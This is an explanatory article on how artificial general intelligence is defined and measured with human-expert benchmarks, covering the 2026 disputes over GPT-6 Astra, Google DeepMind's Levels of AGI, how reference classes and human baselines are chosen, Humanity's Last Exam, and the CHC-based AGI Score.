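# Human-expert benchmarks as measures of artificial general intelligence, and what they leave out

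## What is meant by general intelligence and by a human-expert benchmark

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that is capable across a wide range of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. Definitions of AGI differ on which tasks it must perform and how well. Most require it to perform as well as a person, or as well as an expert. Researchers look for evidence of AGI using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A human-expert benchmark is one for which skilled people supply the tasks, the answers or the pass mark.

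A public dispute in September 2026 showed how little people agree on what these terms mean. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He told reporters "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to the technology site Android Authority, but did not declare it on OpenAI's behalf. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the model that reached AGI might be the previous one, Astra, or the next.

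Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification that "AGI has arrived". He had a financial interest in the claim, since Nvidia's chips trained Astra and the company had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out. That does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to ask what test supports his claim.

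In March Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he left that definition out of the September post, as Roytburg noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, responded to both men on September 10. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The society then compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It found evidence on several dimensions but no direct evaluation of Astra on others.

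Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it. The society also said that what several AI systems can do together is not evidence of what any one of them can do alone.

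### The human yardstick since 1950

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the first influential test in 1950. In his imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing wanted to replace the word "intelligent", which had no agreed meaning, with an observable result. Brockman, who read the paper when he was learning to program, told Stratechery that a second idea in it gets much less attention: since nobody could write down rules for every answer, Turing suggested building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments. Later definitions have split in much the same way, between the performance that Turing's test measured and the learning he proposed as the way to achieve it.

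The term AGI is younger. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced it in 1997, the year in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. It caught on in the 2000s among researchers who thought their field had become too absorbed in single tasks such as games, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

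Around the same time, the test of machine intelligence shifted from conversation to paid work. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, wrote in 2005 that systems with true human-level intelligence should be able to "perform the tasks for which humans get paid". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) quotes the line and notes that Nilsson did not use the term AGI. OpenAI took up the idea in its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's standard because the systems must outperform people, not just do their jobs, but looser because they only have to do so at most of the valuable work.

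In the Australian outlet Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the charter's wording. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold could shift with the labour market even if the machine did not change. The definition also leaves out care and ethical judgement when they are unpaid.

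For a time, a lot of money depended on this definition. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared AGI, a declaration that a panel of experts would have to verify. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how such a panel would decide. By the time Astra was released, Brockman told reporters, AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

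In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the newest of the influential human-based definitions, that an AGI should "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measured this as a percentage, the AGI Score, by giving machines the kinds of test that psychologists give people. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that current models fall short of that standard. He had just asked GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model older than Astra, to move some playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

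People often describe this history as one of moving goalposts. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever a machine acquires an ability that once seemed uniquely human, people dismiss that ability as mere mechanism, and much of the history supports him. Chess lost its standing as a proxy for thought after 1997, and when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025, the result got little news coverage. But some of these revisions were reasonable. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, which is good evidence that playing chess well does not require general intelligence.

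Definitions of general intelligence have also become easier for machines to meet. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car, and in 2010 Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the coffee test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Robots continued to struggle with such tasks. According to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI then left out physical tasks and covered only cognitive ones, and later only what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

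### Two questions that sort the definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues classify these definitions by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn them, and by which tasks are in scope. The scope can be all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks people can do, or only the important tasks people can do.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", by which they meant every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Goldfeder and colleagues would rather drop the term AGI and aim for a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important, including things that people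 cannot do.

| Definition | Do or learn? | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, 2005 | Do | Paid human work |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Do | All computable environments |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Do | Most economically valuable work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Do | The cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult |
| ARC Prize, 2026 | Learn | Any skill a person can acquire |
| Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026 | Learn | Anything important, whether or not people can do it |

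Human-expert benchmarks fit the definitions of AGI that are based on performing human tasks. They measure what a system can do when tested, on problems that people chose because people find them hard or valuable. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this a weakness, arguing that defining AGI by performance leaves no obvious way to measure it except to keep adding benchmarks, while defining it by learning provides a natural metric, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. They are right that the list of benchmarks has no end, but a tester who measures learning speed must still choose which new tasks to set, and so must also decide what range of tasks to cover.

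Breadth and level of performance are also separate. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but would attempt almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford emphasized breadth, and on that basis announced in 2023 that AGI was already here. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, also from 2023, grades the two separately. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point" on the scale and that he had always expected machines to pass it.

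Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the six families of definition considered, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, psychological testing and skill acquisition did not. The economic family was inconclusive without data on machines replacing workers, and the sixth rejects yes-or-no verdicts altogether. The individual verdicts carry little weight, because one author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence predates Astra. The differences between them are harder to dismiss because every definition was applied to the same systems and evidence.

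Aguilera Briones traces much of that spread to parameters that the definitions leave unstated. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" is ambiguous unless the definition specifies which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Johnson asked almost the same questions about OpenAI's other definition of AGI, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and also asked about the tools and memory that the machine may use.

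### The vocabulary of testing

The bar exam is a simple example of a human-expert benchmark, because lawyers write the questions and set the pass mark. GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam was in the top tenth of human candidates' scores.

That comparison needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the general public on ARC-AGI-3, its newest puzzle set. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. This leaves out everyone who got stuck, so the baseline describes a typical successful player rather than a typical person.

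Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, so an examiner can infer a person's broader ability from a small sample of questions. The same pattern may not hold for a machine, which could have seen similar questions in training. Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with a given score on the bar exam will not necessarily be able to do what a person with that score could do.

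A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the company's *GPT-6 Astra* describes this as the limit of what the test can measure. The next model may be far better at mathematics, but it can score at most two percentage points higher.

The harness is the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. It can affect the score as much as the model does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with a harness that kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. Astra's two published scores on ARC-AGI-3,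 62.7% and 99.9%, also differ because of the harness.

### Three claims that a score can seem to support

These terms make it easier to see how the argument of September 2026 went wrong. People may draw three different conclusions from a high score: that the machine matches people on this test, that it has the ability the test is meant to measure, and that it is generally intelligent.

Test scores can show that a machine matches people on a test, provided that the tester states the human baseline and the harness. Brockman's launch-day post that ARC-AGI-3 "is now saturated" was a claim of this kind, and the scores under one of the two harnesses support it. A claim that the machine has the underlying ability requires evidence of construct validity, such as success on different tasks that should require the same ability. A claim of general intelligence also requires a definition of the term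 and evidence from across the whole scope of that definition.

ARC Prize reported that Astra had passed human parity by its benchmark's own measure, and called the result meaningful progress towards generalization. It declined to call the model AGI because the benchmark's puzzles, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, interprets the test even more narrowly, as a measure of fluid intelligence (roughly, reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and efficient adaptation.

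The sceptics were not always as careful. Johnson correctly told Information Age that a high score establishes strong performance on that benchmark and cannot show by itself that a system has crossed into a different category of intelligence. She also said that she did not believe Astra was AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by, but if that is so, nobody can deny the claim either. Walsh promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Failing at such things would be strong evidence that Astra does not match every human cognitive ability. It would be little evidence that Astra falls short of the charter's definition, because that definition concerns economically valuable work, and eight-year-olds are rarely paid to work.

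## Whose performance counts as human level

Walsh's eight-year-old and the paid workers in OpenAI's charter belong to different reference classes, meaning the groups of people a tester compares a machine with. "Human level" does not refer to a particular level until someone chooses a reference class.

Definitions of AGI use at least five reference classes. Some refer to a typical adult. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), which introduced the AGI Score, uses a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter implies a specialist, because it defines AGI by economically valuable work, much of which is done by trained people. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a stricter definition, which requires a machine to perform every human cognitive skill "better than the smartest humans". A fifth reference class is all experts combined, so that the machine is compared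 with lawyers on law and with chemists on chemistry.

### An example with ten fields

Suppose an exam covers ten fields equally. Each expert scores 90% in their own field and 10%, the same as people with no training, in each of the other nine. An expert's average is therefore (90 + 9 × 10) / 10, or 18%. A machine scores 50% in every field.

| Reference class | Human average | Result for the machine |
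|---|---|---|
| An adult with no specialism | 10% | Wins in all ten fields |
| One expert | 18% | Wins on average and in nine fields, loses by 40 points in the expert's own |
| All ten experts combined | 90% | Loses in all ten fields |

Percentiles do not solve the problem, because they depend on the comparison group. If one adult in a hundred is an expert in any given field, a machine that scores above every non-expert but below every expert in each field outperforms 99% of adults and no experts. Evaluators could accurately place the same scores at the 99th percentile among adults or at the bottom among experts.

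The right comparison depends on what people want to infer from the definition. An employer with a legal problem hires a lawyer and does not care how that lawyer would do in the other nine fields. A definition about replacing workers should compare the machine with specialists, one field at a time, and by that standard this machine fails completely. A definition about matching the breadth of a person's mind should compare it with one person across all the fields, and by that standard it does very well. A claim about what machines could do for science as a whole requires comparing the machine with all the experts combined, and even that is too low a bar, because real experts can consult each other.

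The average of 18% is the least useful figure, since hardly anyone needs a person who is equally good at ten unrelated subjects. But people use this kind of average when they compare a model's total score on a broad exam with what a single expert would get.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The best-known attempt to replace a single human level with a graded scale came from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. They argued that a definition of AGI should

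- judge what a system can do and not the process by which it does it;
- consider both how general it is and how well it performs;
- require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones;
- count what a system has the potential to do, even if nobody has deployed it;
- rely on realistic tasks that people value;
- describe stages on a path and not a single finishing line.

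The first principle means that an AGI need not think as people do or be conscious. Morris and colleagues follow Turing here, and add the practical reason that researchers can measure performance but have no agreed method for detecting consciousness.

Their scale separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance). The examples below are their classifications, mostly from 2023.

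| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | A calculator program | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the early 1970s | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | Not yet achieved |
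| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Not yet achieved |

A general system is rated at a level when it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may be much better at a few. The chatbots of 2023, for example, wrote short essays at the Competent level but were rated Emerging overall because they were worse at mathematics and unreliable about facts. Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from a person doing everything to an AI agent working alone. People may prefer to use even a very capable system only as a tool.

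Most of the older definitions fit somewhere on the scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced that AGI had already arrived, and Morris and colleagues place that claim at the Emerging AGI level. They consider Competent AGI the best match for many other definitions, including Legg's early one, and match OpenAI's standard of replacing labour to Exceptional AGI. People who disagree about whether AGI is here may therefore agree about what current systems can do but have different levels in mind.

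For Levels 2 to 4, Morris and colleagues calculate percentiles only among adults who have the relevant skill. They would compare a machine's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Without this rule, a machine could rank high in Finnish just because most people don't speak it. The rule is harder to apply to skills that people have in degrees. Someone who passed chemistry at school and a chemistry professor both have some skill in chemistry, and a group's median depends on how many of each it includes.

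Morris and colleagues do not always follow the rule themselves. They rated DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. This compares the program with the general public, most of whom draw badly. The definition of Expert requires a comparison with people who can draw, and DALL-E 2 might have rated lower against them.

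The reference class changes again at the two ends of the scale, to an unskilled person at Level 1 and to everybody at Level 5. A system that climbs the scale is therefore compared with different people at different levels. In the ten-field example, the machine that scores 50% everywhere is far better than an unskilled person in every field, but all the skilled people outscore it, so it stays at Level 1 (Emerging) with a machine that scores 11%.

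According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that Morris and colleagues allowed only two values for generality, narrow and general. They proposed five levels of generality to go with the levels of performance, based on how many kinds of task an agent masters. The criticism is fair, because a system that is Competent at 45% of cognitive tasks and one that is Competent at a single task both fall short of "most", though the first is much closer to being general.

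Morris and colleagues also left the set of tasks open and did not propose a benchmark. They declined to say what share of the tasks a system would have to pass, except that it would be very high and probably below 100%. There is therefore no official answer to whether a current model is Competent AGI. Aguilera Briones adds that the scale has no set procedure for changing its levels or choosing its benchmarks, which leaves both decisions to the laboratory that wrote it.

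### What Google DeepMind has changed since

The September 2025 revision renamed Level 4, which had been "Virtuoso", as "Exceptional". The 99th percentile stayed where it was.

In March 2026, a separate framework from Google DeepMind made a more important change to the comparison group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which Morris and Legg also worked on, proposes testing machines on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and reporting the percentage of people a machine outperforms on each. These people are a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, rather than adults who have the particular skill, as in the earlier framework.

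The new sample is easier to recruit, and it makes sense for a faculty such as attention, which has no professional experts. But it sets a much lower standard for specialist knowledge. Burnell and colleagues count legal, medical and financial knowledge as parts of memory, and a representative sample contains few lawyers or doctors. On questions like those in the ten-field example, the machine that cannot rate above Emerging on the older scale would be at about the 99th percentile on the new one.

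Burnell and colleagues write that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample. They add that such a result would need further scrutiny, because any practical sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability. They considered requiring a machine to match the best person in the sample, which would be a somewhat stronger test. But nobody can say very precisely how good the best person in a sample should be, because one unusual recruit can change the answer.

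### How experts write an exam for machines

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, has one of the clearest sets of human scores. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions. Other experts, who had or were studying for a doctorate in the same field, answered 65% correctly, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes the experts recognized in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they typically spent more than half an hour on each question and could search the web.

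The best system based on GPT-4 scored 39%, which put it above one human level and below another on the same questions, as in the ten-field example. GPQA is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model had outscored a group of people with doctorates on the Diamond subset. That subset consists of the 198 questions on which experts had agreed and most outsiders had failed.

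Models were also nearing the maximum score on broader tests. By the time *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) appeared in Nature, they had passed 90% on Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a popular set of exam questions in many subjects. The article describes a benchmark better known as Humanity's Last Exam, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI.

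Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions supplied the questions, according to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and could become co-authors if the organizers accepted one of their questions.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked and refined the remaining questions, and the organizers made the final selection. The best of the early 2025 models tested scored 8.0% on the full set.

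That figure made machines look further behind than they were. The organizers had thrown out the questions that models could answer, so the low score was partly a result of that selection. The score showed that people could still write questions the models couldn't answer, but not how often the models would fail on questions experts face at work.

Scores have since risen a lot. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The exam's makers have also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on that version in October. These two scores are weak evidence of which model is better, because the models were tested on different sets of questions.

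What people would score is much less clear. *ReThinker* (2026), which describes a system for scientific reasoning, puts the average accuracy of human experts above 90%, but does not say in that passage who the experts were. Nobody could reach 90% alone on an exam that covers more than 100 disciplines. The number is only plausible as a combined score, with each expert answering questions in their own field. Even then it looks high. Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with one another on 15.4% of the questions, so a group of experts might well agree with the official answers less than 90% of the time.

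An expert's score also depends on the mix of subjects. Mathematics makes up 45% of the 2,158 text-only questions that *ReThinker* counts, more than four times the share of any other field. A mathematician who gets 90% of the mathematics right and 10% of everything else would score about 46%. An equally expert biologist who gets 90% right in biology and medicine, which make up 10% of the questions, and 10% of everything else would score about 18%.

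### How researchers collect a human baseline

In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of AI models and found the methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and machines. They advise on how many people should take part, how researchers should recruit and pay them, and whether people and machines work under the same conditions.

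*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) already provides a standard for reports on whether models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. A developer that follows it states how many people took the test, their qualifications, how it recruited them, and whether that was likely to bias the sample. It also reports how much time they had, which resources they could use, and any important differences between their test and the model's. A developer may omit the human baseline if collecting one would be too expensive, illegal or unsafe, but must explain why.

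Percentiles estimated from small samples are imprecise. If a machine outperforms half of a random sample of 63 people, its true position could easily be anywhere from the 38th to the 62nd percentile of the population. With 424 people, the range narrows to about the 45th to the 55th. Measuring performance near the top of the scale takes far more people than measuring it near the middle. Only about four people in a sample of 424 would be above the 99th percentile, and in a sample of 63 there might be none, so a claim that a machine is Exceptional could rest on a few volunteers.

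A large sample does not help if the recruitment is skewed. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether chatbots that play a character stay consistent, compares them with 63 people. Its researchers recruited participants by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in others they know. The researchers acknowledge that this skewed the sample towards South Koreans. They stopped recruiting once the averages had settled, having found no significant difference between the whole group before and after each wave of recruits.

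This check was almost certain to succeed, because 53 of the 63 people in the final group were also in the group the researchers compared it with. Even a truly stable average would only have shown that more recruits of the same sort gave the same answers, not what a different set of people would have done.

Pay and effort are harder to judge from outside. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. They came from a pool with experience of evaluating AI and were paid £15 an hour, and anyone who failed one of three attention checks was excluded. Participants answered an average of 18 questions in 53 minutes, or about three minutes per question. The outsiders who took GPQA spent ten times as long per question. Both are legitimate ways to measure people, but a machine that outperforms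 people who spend three minutes on a question may not outperform the same people when they spend thirty.

The participants could also search the internet and use AI tools, provided that they did not rely on AI alone. That suits a study of how people and AI complement each other, but the results would be misleading as a baseline for unaided people because they would partly reflect the AI tools' output.

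Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and machines the same tools, instructions and answer format, but testers must still decide which tools to allow. In a test of memory for historical events, they point out, a system with internet access shows only that it can search. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that driver is the realistic alternative. Testers may therefore have to remove tools when measuring an ability, but should usually allow them when deciding whether to use the machine.

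### Is an expert bar a human bar?

Most people would fail Humanity's Last Exam badly, but hardly anyone thinks this shows they lack general intelligence. A critic can therefore object that a test nearly everyone would fail does not set a standard for human-level performance.

The objection also applies to the Levels. Somebody a little above average can reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on everyday tasks, such as reading a letter or planning a journey, but nobody can reach the 50th percentile of lawyers, surgeons, chemists and translators all at once on professional tasks. If professional tasks make up most of the list, no human being meets the standard for Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that individual people do not perform consistently across all tasks but are generally intelligent anyway.

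This is a good argument against making expert exams a condition of general intelligence. It is weaker against definitions based on a machine's effects. If one system can do the work of lawyers and chemists as well as they can, the consequences will be large whether or not any one person could do both jobs, and comparing the system with an average adult would not reveal them. But such a definition concerns effects rather than a humanlike breadth of mind, and its supporters would be clearer if they did not call the threshold "human level".

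A high bar can also miss basic failures, since a machine could pass exams that defeat professors and still fail at things most people find easy. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues want tests that vary in difficulty for humans, including some that are easy for people and hard for AI. Morris and colleagues similarly say that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to deny the system a level. Walsh's eight-year-old is a more useful comparison than a professor for finding such tasks.

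### Whether people differ too much to define a level

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, rejects the human standard altogether. He argues that saying a machine performs "at the level of a human" lacks a reference point, because people differ in culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to add up their abilities, and no fixed budget of time or resources within which to compare them. Choosing a representative group would not help, he adds, because humans are not general in any formal sense. They are good at tasks their surroundings prepared them for and bad at others, such as large-scale arithmetic. He concludes that human-level intelligence is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition.

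Instead of using that standard, he defines generality relative to a task distribution, meaning how likely each task is to come up. A system's generality is its expected performance on tasks drawn from that distribution, within a stated budget of computing power, memory, time and tools. He regards a claim of AGI without a distribution and a budget as undefined rather than false.

In the ten-field example, if a share *w* of the tasks comes from an expert's own field, the expert's expected score is 90*w* + 10(1 − *w*), or 10 + 80*w*. The machine scores 50 whatever the mix. When all ten fields are equally likely, *w* is 0.1 and the expert scores 18, well below the machine. The two are level at *w* = 0.5. An expert who spends nine-tenths of the working day within the field scores 82 on that mix of tasks, so the machine would be worse at the expert's job.

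Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the tasks can make a system lose its status as an AGI. How worrying this is depends on what counts as small. If a tester replaces 1% of the tasks, the average score can fall by at most one percentage point, so the verdict changes only for a system that was already close to the pass mark. If the tester instead rewords every task slightly, the score can collapse, because a system may depend on the exact wording. Only the second case reveals a serious weakness, which testers can look for by rewording their questions.

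His last result is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI. The same is true of many simpler questions about programs, including whether a program will ever stop. Programmers still test their software, and professions license people without proof that they will always do well. The result rules out certainty, which Morris and colleagues never claimed. They wrote that once a system has passed most of a benchmark, including new tasks that testers keep adding, its remaining failures may be too unusual to matter in practice.

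Majumdar is right that the phrase has no exact meaning on its own, but it can still be useful, like many words that have unclear boundaries and clear cases on either side. In the example, a machine that scored 5% in all ten fields would be below human level by every reference class, and one that scored 95% would be above it. People can use the phrase for both machines without agreeing on a definition. Between 10% and 90%, the verdict depends on the reference class, so anyone claiming human-level performance in that range needs to specify which humans they mean.

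## Scoring a machine against the profile of human abilities

A claim that a machine performs at human level has to specify which humans it matches and in which abilities. *A Definition of AGI* does this in unusual detail. It divides the mind of a well-educated adult into ten abilities, awards a machine up to ten points for each, and adds the points to get the AGI Score. Most disputes about the score concern the list of abilities, which psychologists drew up by studying people, and the decision to add the points.

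### Where the ten abilities come from

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities named after three psychologists. They and others built it with factor analysis. Researchers give many people many tests and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair correlate. If people who do well on vocabulary also tend to do well on general knowledge, but neither score predicts much about how well they can rotate shapes in their heads, the first two tests probably draw on something that the third does not. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that would produce the observed correlations.

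In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively. He proposed a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, to explain the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. General factors from independently built sets of tests also correlate with each other above 0.95.

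CHC theory puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as memory span, at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory. They dropped six of the 16 broad abilities on a standard list, mostly physical or sensory ones such as touch and smell, and based their ten machine abilities on the rest. The match is not exact. For example, the AGI Score counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities, while the standard list treats them as one.

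### From human tests to points

*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks, gives examples and sets pass marks for the AGI Score. People then test a system with the best questions they can find, rather than with a dataset that a computer can mark, so different testers may arrive at different totals.

Some tasks come straight from psychology. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and must notice when the rule changes. A system that makes fewer than 15 errors earns the point for adaptation. Other tasks come from school exams or AI benchmarks. A score above 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, earns both arithmetic points if the system has not memorized the answers. To test long-term memory, the tester might show the system a 3,000-word story, give it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, then open a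 new session and ask about the plot.

The level of human ability a machine must match varies between tasks. To earn the points for fluency, on tasks such as listing uses for a pencil in one minute, it must match a typical well-educated adult. Full marks for induction require a score at the 90th percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes. The science requirement is more lenient, since a system that knows physics and chemistry gets both points even if it knows no biology. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all ten areas, not just anyone with a college degree. A machine could therefore score well below 100% and still match most well-educated adults.

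These are the full results for the two models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Points available for each part | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
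| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, understanding other minds 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, links between them 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, not making things up 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generating images 3, visual reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
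| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten tests, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **100** | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Neither part of long-term memory improved.

In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for these two models, so the 57% describes a system that OpenAI has since superseded, not current AI. Later progress might also move the total less than people expect. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their adaptation test, which uses card sorting, as related to ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra passed human parity. If Astra also succeeded at card sorting, it would gain one point over GPT-5. Its results in research mathematics would add nothing, because GPT-5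 already had all ten points for mathematics.

### What the weights reward

Planning and adaptation are worth one point each, while long-term memory storage is worth ten. A system that failed every planning test and passed everything else would score 99%. Being unable to draw circles quickly with a mouse, one of the ten tests of speed, would lower its score by the same amount as being unable to plan.

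The planning point is also fairly easy to earn, and GPT-5 received it. A system must score 90% on two benchmarks, which contain problems such as fitting visits to three cities into a 14-day trip and rearranging stacks of blocks. Neither benchmark requires a system to carry out a plan over weeks and revise it when something goes wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they did not want to assume which abilities matter most in AI. Reasoning tests predict well how people will do on other mental tests, which might justify giving reasoning more than ten points, but the same may not be true of machines. But with equal weights, the score depends on how the abilities are divided. If storage and retrieval counted as a single memory ability, as on the standard CHC list, there would be nine abilities and GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%.

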